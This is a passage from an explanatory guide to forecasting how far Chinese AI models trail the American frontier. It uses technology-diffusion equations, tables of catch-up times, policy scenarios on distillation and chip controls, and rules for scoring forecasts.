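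Scores also go out of date. Samsung would have scored poorly on skills in 1983, but within about five years it trailed the leaders by about a year or less. The Soviet experts expected to need about three years to train a steel plant's staff, and the Karelian specialists had two-year contracts. A state that is hiring and training seriously could gain a point in that time, so the forecaster should repeat the scoring at least once a year. It also helps to have two people score each state separately. If their overall scores differ by more than half a point, the forecaster should run the forecast with both.

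## Calculating the catch-up time

A catch-up forecast combines three rates: how fast the leader advances, how fast the follower advances through its own research, and how fast the leader's technology spreads to the follower. Economists worked out much of the arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI, while studying why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't.

### Learning in proportion to the gap

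Nelson and Phelps (1966) began *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* with the example of American farmers. Educated farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could judge what farm journals and seed companies told them. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until their better-educated friends had succeeded with the new methods.

To turn this into an equation, let *T* be the level of technology that people would use if knowledge spread instantly, and *A* the level they actually use. Then

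d*A*/d*t* = Φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*)

where *h* is the level of education and Φ(*h*) is the share of the gap that people close each year, which rises with education. If *T* grows at a constant rate λ, then *A* eventually grows at λ too, whatever the level of education. Education determines how far behind people settle:

(*T* − *A*) / *A* = λ / Φ(*h*)

Suppose knowledge grows by 2% a year. If people close 10% of the gap each year, the available technology settles 20% above the technology in use. If they close only 5%, it settles 40% above. The gap disappears only if knowledge stops growing (λ = 0).

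For a state, Φ(*h*) corresponds to the diffusion rate and *h* to absorptive capacity. The equation has no term for the follower's own discoveries, so it needs one before it can describe China.

### Followers that never converge

The equation also implies that a follower learns faster the further it falls behind, which is hard to believe of a country with very few engineers. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared it with an alternative in which distant technology is harder to adopt. In the alternative, the follower's productivity grows each year by

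*g* + *c* × (1 − *A*/*A*ₗ)

where *g* is growth from its own innovation, *c* is the strength of catch-up, and *A*ₗ is the leader's productivity. Both *g* and *c* rise with education. The bracket can never exceed 1, so the follower cannot grow faster than *g* + *c*. If the leader grows by 2% a year, a follower with *g* = 0.5% and *c* = 1% can manage at most 1.5% and falls further behind forever. With *c* = 3%, it settles at half the leader's productivity.

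Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured this alternative. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

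The exact threshold is not very reliable. It comes from a regression without a constant term, and adding one implies no positive threshold. The 22 correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the threshold was estimated from the same growth data. But Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, also found a minimum level of human capital, using different data. Technology transfer by American multinationals, a lawful channel, raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones.

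Nobody has estimated a threshold for AI, but China is close enough to the frontier that it must be above any plausible one. It is therefore reasonable to start with the simpler rule that a state learns in proportion to the gap.

### Adding the follower's own research

Gan adds own research to that rule. If *G* is the capability gap, the follower's speed is *a* + δ*G*. When the leader moves at speed ν, the gap changes each month by the leader's speed minus the follower's:

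d*G*/d*t* = ν − *a* − δ*G*

If the leader halts, ν is zero and the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G*. That expression equals δ × (*G* + *a*/δ), so the quantity *G* + *a*/δ falls by a constant proportion each month. Starting from a gap of *G*₀,

*G*(*t*) + *a*/δ = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*)

The follower catches up when *G*(*t*) reaches zero. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*, and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

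*T*∗ = ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) / δ

The ratio δ*G*₀/*a* is the rate at which the follower learns from the leader at the moment of the halt, divided by the rate at which it advances through its own research. When the ratio is very small, *T*∗ is close to *G*₀/*a*, the time the follower would need to catch up by its own research alone.

If the leader keeps moving, the gap stops changing when ν = *a* + δ*G*. It therefore settles at

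*G*∗ = (ν − *a*) / δ

and approaches that resting gap along the path

*G*(*t*) = *G*∗ + (*G*₀ − *G*∗) × e^(−δ*t*)

Diffusion alone cannot close the gap while the leader keeps advancing. A follower that does no research of its own advances at speed δ*G*, which falls as the gap narrows. Once that speed matches the leader's, the gap stops shrinking. To draw level, the follower must do enough research of its own to outpace the leader without diffusion. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about laboratories with little computing power. Replicating the leader's methods or training on its outputs mainly helps them catch up, and they could overtake it only by innovating faster themselves.

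### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest in months of leader progress, where one unit is what the leader gains in a month at its present pace. Then ν = 1, and a resting gap of six units is also a calendar lag of six months. The first section's example becomes *a* = 0.20 and δ = 0.133, so

*G*∗ = (1 − 0.20) / 0.133 ≈ 6

*T*∗ = ln(1 + 0.133 × 6 / 0.20) / 0.133 ≈ 12

The table shows what happens if one rate changes while the gap is six months. The last column assumes the leader halts after the gap has settled at its new level.

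| Change | *a* | δ | Gap after a year | Resting gap | Catch-up time from the resting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.133 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12 months |
| Diffusion halves | 0.20 | 0.067 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 24 months |
| Diffusion doubles | 0.20 | 0.267 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6 months |
| Own research halves | 0.10 | 0.133 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 17 months |
| Own research doubles | 0.40 | 0.133 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 7 months |

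Halving the diffusion rate δ doubles the resting gap, but the actual gap widens to that level slowly. It covers half the remaining distance every ln(2)/δ months, which is 10.4 months at the reduced rate. A forecaster who expected a new restriction to take full effect within a year would overestimate the gap at the end of that year by almost three months.

The follower's own research affects the catch-up time much more than the lag. Halving it lengthens the lag by less than a month, because a wider gap lets the follower learn more. But it adds five months to the catch-up time, because once the leader stops, the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. In this model, even a follower with no research of its own would settle only 7.5 months behind, but it would never quite reach a leader that had stopped.

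Gan derives a rule for small changes in *a* and δ, assuming the gap stays at its present size. Cutting *a* by 1% lengthens the catch-up time by about 1% of the lag, and cutting δ by 1% lengthens it by about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, a 10% cut in either rate adds about 0.6 months.

The same equations give the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier while the leader keeps advancing. The follower gets there when the distance the leader has covered since today, ν*t*, equals the gap between them at that moment. In the example, this takes six months if diffusion is unchanged and about 8.6 months if it halves today, so even a severe restriction delays this milestone by less than three months.

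### The same lag can have different causes

A stable six-month lag implies only that (1 − *a*)/δ equals six. Many pairs of *a* and δ satisfy that equation, and they give quite different catch-up times.

| *a* | δ | Share of progress from diffusion | Resting gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 95% | 6 | 18.9 months |
| 0.20 | 0.133 | 80% | 6 | 12.1 months |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 50% | 6 | 8.3 months |
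| 0.80 | 0.033 | 20% | 6 | 6.7 months |

While the leader keeps advancing, a follower that produces half of its own progress looks identical to one that produces a twentieth. Gan's fuller model, in which research speeds up over time, has the same problem. With the lag fixed at six months, lowering diffusion's share of the follower's progress from 81% to 41% cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 7.6 months.

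People who disagree about China often disagree about which row of this table applies. The American security agencies' view of distillation suggests a row near the top. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, supports one further down. It argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a good start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning and no example reasoning, though the process was less efficient. The post adds that Chinese laboratories could pay Chinese experts to write the data if they lost access to American models.

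Kyle Chan also told the House committee on China in April 2026 that distillation did not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to innovations in the laboratories' published papers. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. This suggests substantial research, but some of those experiments may have gone into making other laboratories' methods work, which counts as diffusion. This evidence isn't enough to calculate *a*, but it makes the top row, where own research supplies only a twentieth of progress, hard to believe.

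A sudden loss of access would distinguish between the explanations better than more months of stable lag. If diffusion stopped completely, the lag would grow by 1 − *a* each month, which is 0.8 months in the second row and 0.5 in the third. After six months, the lags would be 10.8 and 9 months. A partial cut would reveal much less, because if diffusion halved, the lags after a year would be 9.3 and 8.4 months, a difference smaller than the uncertainty about a single model's score.

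### Where the 94, 80 and 58 percent come from

To separate *a* from δ without such an event, Gan uses the catch-up time as a second piece of information. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

*T*∗ / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the ratio δ*G*₀/*a* from before. The right side depends on *u* alone, so a lag and a catch-up time together determine *u*, and diffusion's share of the follower's progress is *u*/(1 + *u*). Gan assumes a catch-up time of 12 months and tries three lags.

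| Lag | Catch-up time divided by lag | *u* | Diffusion's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

Both inputs to these percentages are judgments rather than measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. The project put the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would take "approximately a year" to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The one-year estimate therefore already depends on a belief about diffusion, and using it to calculate diffusion's share mostly restates that belief as a percentage.

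The result is also sensitive to the guessed catch-up time. With a six-month lag, a catch-up time of nine months implies that diffusion supplies 58% of China's progress, and one of 18 months implies 94%. Nobody can say from experience which is closer, because no leader in AI has stopped advancing. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the percentages shouldn't be used in a forecast as findings.

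The first of two rough checks uses computing power. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. If China has 5% to 25% of the leader's computing power for research and training, as the scoring guide in the last section assumes, its own research rate would be 0.22 to 0.50 of the leader's. With a six-month lag, that implies a catch-up time of eight to 12 months. In the fuller model, Gan's follower does only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which seems too little for China.

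The second check uses an average delay of five to nine months in matching a new method, which implies a diffusion rate of 0.11 to 0.20. But a follower with a stable six-month lag cannot have a diffusion rate above 1/6, or 0.167, because *a* would be negative. A five-month delay is therefore too short, probably because engineering detail takes longer to spread than the method itself. A nine-month delay gives *a* = 0.33 and a catch-up time of about ten months.

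Both checks depend on debatable assumptions, including the square-root rule, but they suggest that a lagging state does somewhat more of its own research than in Gan's 80% case. For a six-month lag, a catch-up time of eight to 12 months is therefore better supported than 12 months alone. The same range of research rates gives 11 to 15 months for an eight-month lag.

### Closing the legal channels

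If channels add up, a forecaster can split the diffusion rate into a legal part and an illegal part:

δ = δ(legal) + δ(illegal)

Distillation supplies between a fifth and four-fifths of China's diffusion, and if Anthropic's allegations are right, most of the detected traffic involved fraud. The legal share could therefore also be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths. The next table shows the effect of closing every legal diffusion channel on the same day while leaving the illegal ones unchanged, with all other rates as in the worked example.

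| Legal share of diffusion | δ that remains | Gap after a year | Resting gap | Catch-up time if the leader halts after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.107 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 15 months |
| 50% | 0.067 | 9.3 | 12 | 21 months |
| 80% | 0.027 | 12.6 | 30 | 37 months |

The resting gap in the last row has little practical use because the gap would take more than two years to get halfway there. The one-year figures are more relevant to policy. They range from a lag about one month longer to a lag twice as long. Closing the illegal channels instead gives the same three rows in reverse order. For example, if 80% of diffusion is legal, stopping all illegal transfer has the effect shown in the first row.

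In practice, restrictions would do less than the table suggests, because the channels overlap and nobody can recall papers or models already in circulation. The follower can also do more of the research itself, as the Zyphra researcher expects. Suppose half of all diffusion is legal, half of the lost diffusion returns through other channels, and the follower raises its own research rate from 0.20 to 0.30. The diffusion rate then falls only to 0.10, and the gap settles at 7 months instead of 12.

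Restricting chips and rented computing lowers *a* more than it lowers δ, so they need separate treatment. Cutting *a* from 0.20 to 0.15 adds only about 0.4 months to the resting gap but two months to the catch-up time. A government that judged its chip controls by the resting gap alone could easily conclude that they had failed.

### What the simple model leaves out

The first omission is a threshold. In the model, a follower learns more as the gap widens, so it eventually stops falling behind. France's record doesn't fit this well. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral's best models gained about 0.8 points a month between July 2024 and May 2025, and between 0.6 and 0.7 a month over the next 11 months, even though the gap had widened. Three models from one company are weak evidence, but the pattern looks more like Benhabib and Spiegel's alternative. A forecaster can allow for this by capping how much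 the follower learns in a month. If France's own research adds 0.2 months of leader progress each month and it can absorb at most 0.5 more, it falls at least another 3.6 months behind every year.

The diffusion rate may also change. SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up* describes the gap between open and closed models as a cycle, in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new idea and the others gradually work it out. It found that in each generation, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. If the diffusion rate had doubled each time and nothing else had changed, the average lag would also have halved. Epoch AI's figures for China show no steady fall in the lag, perhaps because the leader also started new cycles sooner. A constant δ is therefore an average over a cycle, and it will be wrong in the months after a breakthrough.

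Computing power also grows, doubling every six months in Gan's fuller model, so the follower's own research speeds up each year even if the gap is unchanged. A follower that would initially need 12 months to catch a halted leader would need only 8.6 months if both sides stopped for a year and it then resumed alone, and 5.7 months if they stopped for two years. Growth in computing power also makes restrictions on diffusion less effective. Halving δ on the day the leader halts adds 4.4 months to the catch-up time in the simple model but 2.9 months in the fuller one.

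When research accelerates, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Gan considers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with better models speeding up the research. The leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of that capability scale and three to cover the second. By Gan's formula, a follower six months behind when the leader finishes would have covered less than a third of the scale. It would be no further behind in months than at the start, but the gap in capability would be far larger. Epoch AI expects a similar but smaller effect if leading companies can run more of the best models to speed up their own research. A forecast that covers such a period should state the gap in capability as well as in months.

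The equations also stop working once the follower overtakes. If the leader slows to a speed below *a*, the follower draws level after

ln((*G*₀ − *G*∗) / (−*G*∗)) / δ

months, where *G*∗ is now negative. In the worked example, a leader that slowed to a tenth of its present pace would lose its lead after about 16 months. From then on the follower would have nobody to learn from and would advance at only 0.20, a fifth of the old frontier's speed. The former leader could start learning from it in turn, but Gan's equation has no term for that, so a forecaster who wants to know what happens next has to run the calculation again with the roles reversed.

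## Writing the forecast and checking it

A forecast needs a range of dates, whereas a formula gives only one date for each pair of rates. The forecast also needs a rule that lets someone else decide later whether it was right. Two questions about China illustrate how to write such a forecast. The first is when a Chinese developer will match the frontier score of 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November 2026. The second is whether China's calendar lag will be under three months on 31 December 2027.

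### Rules for settling the questions

Both questions resolve on scores in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A fixed target of 174 would be a bad rule because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. It also changed its statistical method in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this change moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The first question should therefore resolve when a Chinese model's central score is within one point of Fable 5.2's in the same version of the index, which currently requires a score of at least 173.

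A forecast question that uses a capability index should specify the index's version. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now ranks 12th in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 47 against 65 for Fable 5.2. It ranked fourth before the firm revised the index in late October, adding harder reasoning tests, real software engineering tasks and more private tests. 祁 considers the new tests fairer, and they may be, but a question that didn't specify the version would have recorded a fall in Chinese capability that never happened.

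"A Chinese developer" should mean any organisation headquartered in China that pre-trained the model itself. Naming one favoured company would be a mistake, since the 12 models that set a new Chinese record on the index between January 2025 and July 2026 came from four companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

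The match counts from the day outsiders could first use the model, even if Epoch scores it months later. If Epoch abandons the index first, the question is void.

The second question uses Epoch's daily rule for the lag, which counts scores within one point as ties. The best Chinese model at the end of 2027 would therefore have to be within a point of the best American score on 30 September.

Neither question is about whether the models are equally useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

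### A starting date for the first question

American developers set 13 records on the index between September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, and June 2026. By 1 September 2026, Chinese developers had matched ten of them, taking between 3.8 and 7.8 months each time. Counting the other three as not yet matched, rather than leaving them out, gives a median of six months, which points to May 2027.

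That is probably too early, because Fable 5.2 was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's trend line gives about 168 for the day of its release, so the model scored six points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. None of the 13 earlier records was more than two points above the line. Most methods that allow for the jump give later dates.

| Method | Date of a Chinese 173 |
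|---|---|
| Median time to match earlier American records | May 2027 |
| Diffusion formula, if the frontier keeps rising from 174 at its old pace | June 2027 |
| Diffusion formula, if the frontier waits for the trend line to catch up | late August 2027 |
| Kimi K3's score plus 14 points a year (the American pace) | late August 2027 |
| Trend line reaches 173 in March, plus a lag of six to eight months | September to November 2027 |
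| Kimi K3's score plus 12 points a year (the Chinese pace since DeepSeek-R1) | November 2027 |

The two formula rows use the rates from the last section's worked example. They also assume that the best Chinese model stood at about 161 in November, based on four months of ordinary progress after Kimi K3.

The median forecast for a match is early September 2027, with a 30% chance by the end of June and an 85% chance by the end of the year.

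### Counting each piece of evidence once

Only changes since September justify adjusting this starting date. Leaky secrets, strong Chinese engineering and scarce chips already affected how quickly Chinese developers matched the earlier records, so the past lags include their effects.

| Evidence | Already in the starting date? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods leak within months | yes | nothing |
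| China can absorb what it obtains | yes | nothing, unless its laboratories lose or gain many staff |
| China has far fewer chips | yes | nothing, unless the ratio changes |
| American companies tightened their defences against distillation in October and November | no | give weight to a scenario in which the defences hold |
| Congress may restrict rented computing or penalise distillation | no | the same scenario |

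A forecaster should account for the defences through the scenario or through a direct adjustment, but not both. Adding a month for them and also giving 35% to a scenario in which they work counts them twice. Using a press estimate can lead to the same error. Ahmed's lag of up to nine months already reflects export controls and the crackdown on distillation, so a forecaster who starts from nine months should not add more time for either.

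### Three scenarios

The probabilities below are illustrative judgments, chosen to be consistent with the evidence in the earlier sections. Another careful forecaster could put any of them ten percentage points higher or lower.

In the first scenario, Chinese laboratories keep gaining knowledge, either because the new defences fail to block everything or because the laboratories replace the lost data by paying experts and doing more reinforcement learning. The starting date does not change.

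In the second, the defences hold across the industry, Washington closes some of the remaining channels, and diffusion falls by about half. Based on the calculation in the last section, this would delay reaching a fixed target by up to three months. Anthropic argued in May that tighter policy could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A 12-month lead is plausible here, but a 24-month lead would require diffusion to stop almost completely.

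In the third, American companies slow down or stop releasing stronger models. Some researchers now argue for this. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could do so because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current gap matters less than the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capability from the part it derives from American models, chips and people, which is much the same as separating own research from diffusion.

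| | Knowledge keeps flowing | The flow slows | The leader slows | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 50% | 35% | 15% | 100% |
| Match by 30 June 2027 | 30% | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Match by 31 December 2027 | 85% | 55% | 60% | 71% |
| Match by 30 June 2028 | 97% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Likely lag at the end of 2027 | 4–8 months | 7–12 months | 0–14 months | – |
| Lag under three months at the end of 2027 | 8% | 2% | 30% | 9% |

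Each combined figure is the average of the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. For the first question, the median is mid-October 2027 and the 80% range is May 2027 to June 2028. The second and third scenarios move the median about five weeks later than the starting date, and this shift is the entire adjustment for policy and secrecy.

### Why a lag under three months is unlikely

For the second question, Epoch AI's September scores show that China's lag was under three months on 24% of the days between o1-mini's release and 1 September 2026. But those days came in short spells after a Chinese release, and none came in the 14 months from July 2025.

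A projection to the end of 2027 supports the same conclusion. On the trend line, the American frontier will be at about 180.5 on 30 September 2027, so China would need about 179.5 three months later. Growth of 12 to 14 points a year from Kimi K3 would take China to between 175 and 178. The requirement may be higher, since Fable 5.2 is well above the trend line. China's best chance of meeting it is an exceptional release in the last weeks of the year.

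In the third scenario, if the American frontier stopped at 174, a Chinese model at 172 on the last day of 2027 would be nearly 14 months behind, because Fable 5.2 came out that long before. A model at 173 would count as level, so a gain of one point would cut the lag from nearly 14 months to zero. The gap in points is therefore much more informative than the lag in this scenario.

### What new evidence should change

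A new observation should change the forecast only to the extent that it was unexpected. Suppose there is no match by the end of June 2027, an outcome the forecast gave a 79% chance. The chance of a match by the end of 2027 then falls from 71% to 63%, which follows from the table alone, and the second scenario's probability rises from 35% to 40%. Lowering the 63% further because "China seems to be struggling" would count the absence of a match twice.

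After a major open-weight release, the forecaster should compare the model's score with the one expected for that date. By mid-March 2027, ordinary progress would take China to about 166, so a model with that score should not change the forecast, however much attention it gets. A score of 170 would be four points high, which could justify bringing the median forward by up to four months. But scores are uncertain by two or three points and some of the surprise will be noise, so two months is enough. Kimi K3 caused a sensation, yet thezvi's *On Kimi K3* noted that its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. But a strong American open-weight model would raise the first scenario's probability, because it would give every follower something new to learn from. For France, it might matter more than anything Moonshot does.

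A new export rule is weak evidence until deliveries change. Weeks after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, the company had earned nothing from those sales, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If Congress closed the loophole for rented computing, it would be reasonable to move ten percentage points from the first scenario to the second, which would lower the chance of a match by the end of 2027 by only three points. Chip rules mostly affect the follower's own research, and their effects take a year or more to show up in released models, so they matter more to forecasts for 2029.

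If an American company withholds its best model, the public frontier stalls, and the measured lag can shrink while the true lag grows. The forecaster should raise the third scenario's probability and keep a separate estimate of the internal frontier. Diffusion also slows because followers can't learn from the withheld model. If a Chinese company keeps its best model closed but sells access, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories increasingly do, Epoch can still score it. If the company keeps the model entirely internal, the forecaster should expect a public match later but shouldn't lower the estimate of Chinese ability.

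**A jump in domestic chip output.** Anthropic's essay cites an estimate that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 to 2% in 2027, so Huawei would have to double its forecast 2027 output to keep its 2026 share. If China did better and doubled all the computing power its laboratories use for research, its own research rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.28 under the square-root rule in the last section. The lag would settle at 5.4 months instead of six, and the time needed to catch up with a halted leader would fall from 12 months to nine and a half. New chips also have to be installed and used before they improve a model. An announcement after mid-2027 should barely change the forecast for either question here.

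### How earlier forecasts did

The best-known forecast of the lag comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which had China trailing by three to six months through 2028. The forecast has been good so far. On the September scores, with ties allowed, the lag was within that range on 63% of days from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to 1 September 2026. It was longer on 30% of days and shorter on 6%, and it averaged 5.3 months.

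Its reasons have held up less well. The scenario assumed that China would steal algorithmic secrets and finished model weights, and that from 2026 it would pool most of its chips in one national project. Instead, the competing companies Gul describes kept China close, and the best-documented channel is distillation. Anyone using a forecast to decide what to restrict needs it to be right about the mechanism as well as the number. The forecasting project's estimate of chip shares was more accurate, with the United States keeping about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

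Statements by officials and experts are easier to score when they include a number. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in April 2024 that China was two years behind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that it was three to six months behind.

After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the US had lost its lead. Earlier estimates of a six-to-12-month lead had reassured American AI leaders and policymakers, the outlet reported. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The newsletter Interconnects was more careful and suggested that the gap had narrowed from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

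| Statement | Estimated lag | Lag on Epoch's index at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai, April 2024 | 24 months | 13 months |
| Sacks, June 2025 | 3–6 months | 2–3 months |
| Estimates from before Kimi K3, reported by Axios | 6–12 months | 7.1 months (15 July 2026) |
| Axios, July 2026 | none | 4.4 months |
| Fedasiuk, after Kimi K3 | none | 4.4 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | 3–5 months | 4.4 months |

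The index is only one measure, and its rule for ties makes lags look short. Even so, in the worst errors, people treated an extreme point of the cycle as normal. Tsai spoke just before a Chinese model matched GPT-4, and the claims of parity came within weeks of a big release.

Many other claims cannot be scored. Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% gap, which ChinaTechNews.com reported in July, and the 3% in China Daily can't be converted into months. An expert's description in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), "narrow and fragile", can't be converted either.

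Expert panels and prediction markets add little because their questions have mostly been about when AI will pass some milestone, and seldom about how far apart two countries will be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the whole field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate on.

Sarma and colleagues also report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The shift suggests that forecasters had expected too little progress, but by itself it is weak evidence about the gap between countries. If both countries advance 20% faster than expected and the follower stays six months behind, a forecaster who badly underestimated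 each country's progress could still have predicted the lag correctly. Fast progress can also widen a gap. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems when some American models were close to 90%. Past underestimates of AI progress are a mild reason to expect a Chinese model to reach 173 sooner, because that target is fixed, but they are not a reason to expect a shorter lag.

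The forecasts in this section can be scored the same way. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a Chinese model reaches 173 in November 2027, the three combined probabilities for the first question (21%, 71% and 92%) will have an average score of 0.045. Answering 50% each time would score 0.25. One or two questions can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so it helps to add smaller questions that resolve every few months, such as whether a Chinese model will score above 166 by the end of March 2027.

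### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign that a forecast contains it |
|---|---|
| Using release dates as if they showed internal capability | The lag shrinks when the leader delays a release |
| Trusting contaminated benchmarks | The follower does much better on public tests than on private tests of the same skill |
| Treating similarity as proof of transfer | The follower must have begun its model before the leader's came out |
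| Choosing only successful cases | Every past follower in the comparison has a date of parity |
| Assuming a frozen frontier | The forecast calls reaching today's best score "catching up" |

The first error can change an estimate by months. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months by comparing the release dates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview internally in February, and estimated the true gap at about six months.

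Contamination is harder to prove than the table suggests, since a model may score lower on a private test only because that test is harder. Comparing the two countries' models helps separate these explanations. If both lose ten points on the private version, the test is harder, but if only the follower's model does, its public scores were probably inflated. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a test that was sound when the forecaster wrote the question may be useless by the time the question resolves.

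Z.ai's release of GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case in which similarity did not prove transfer. Forecasters can avoid choosing only successes by including followers that never reached parity, such as the Soviet computer makers.

The easiest mistake to make with the first question is to treat the American frontier as fixed. A newspaper may well report "China reaches 174 in October 2027" as "China catches up in October 2027." On the trend line, the American frontier will be at about 181 by then, and China will still be more than six months behind.
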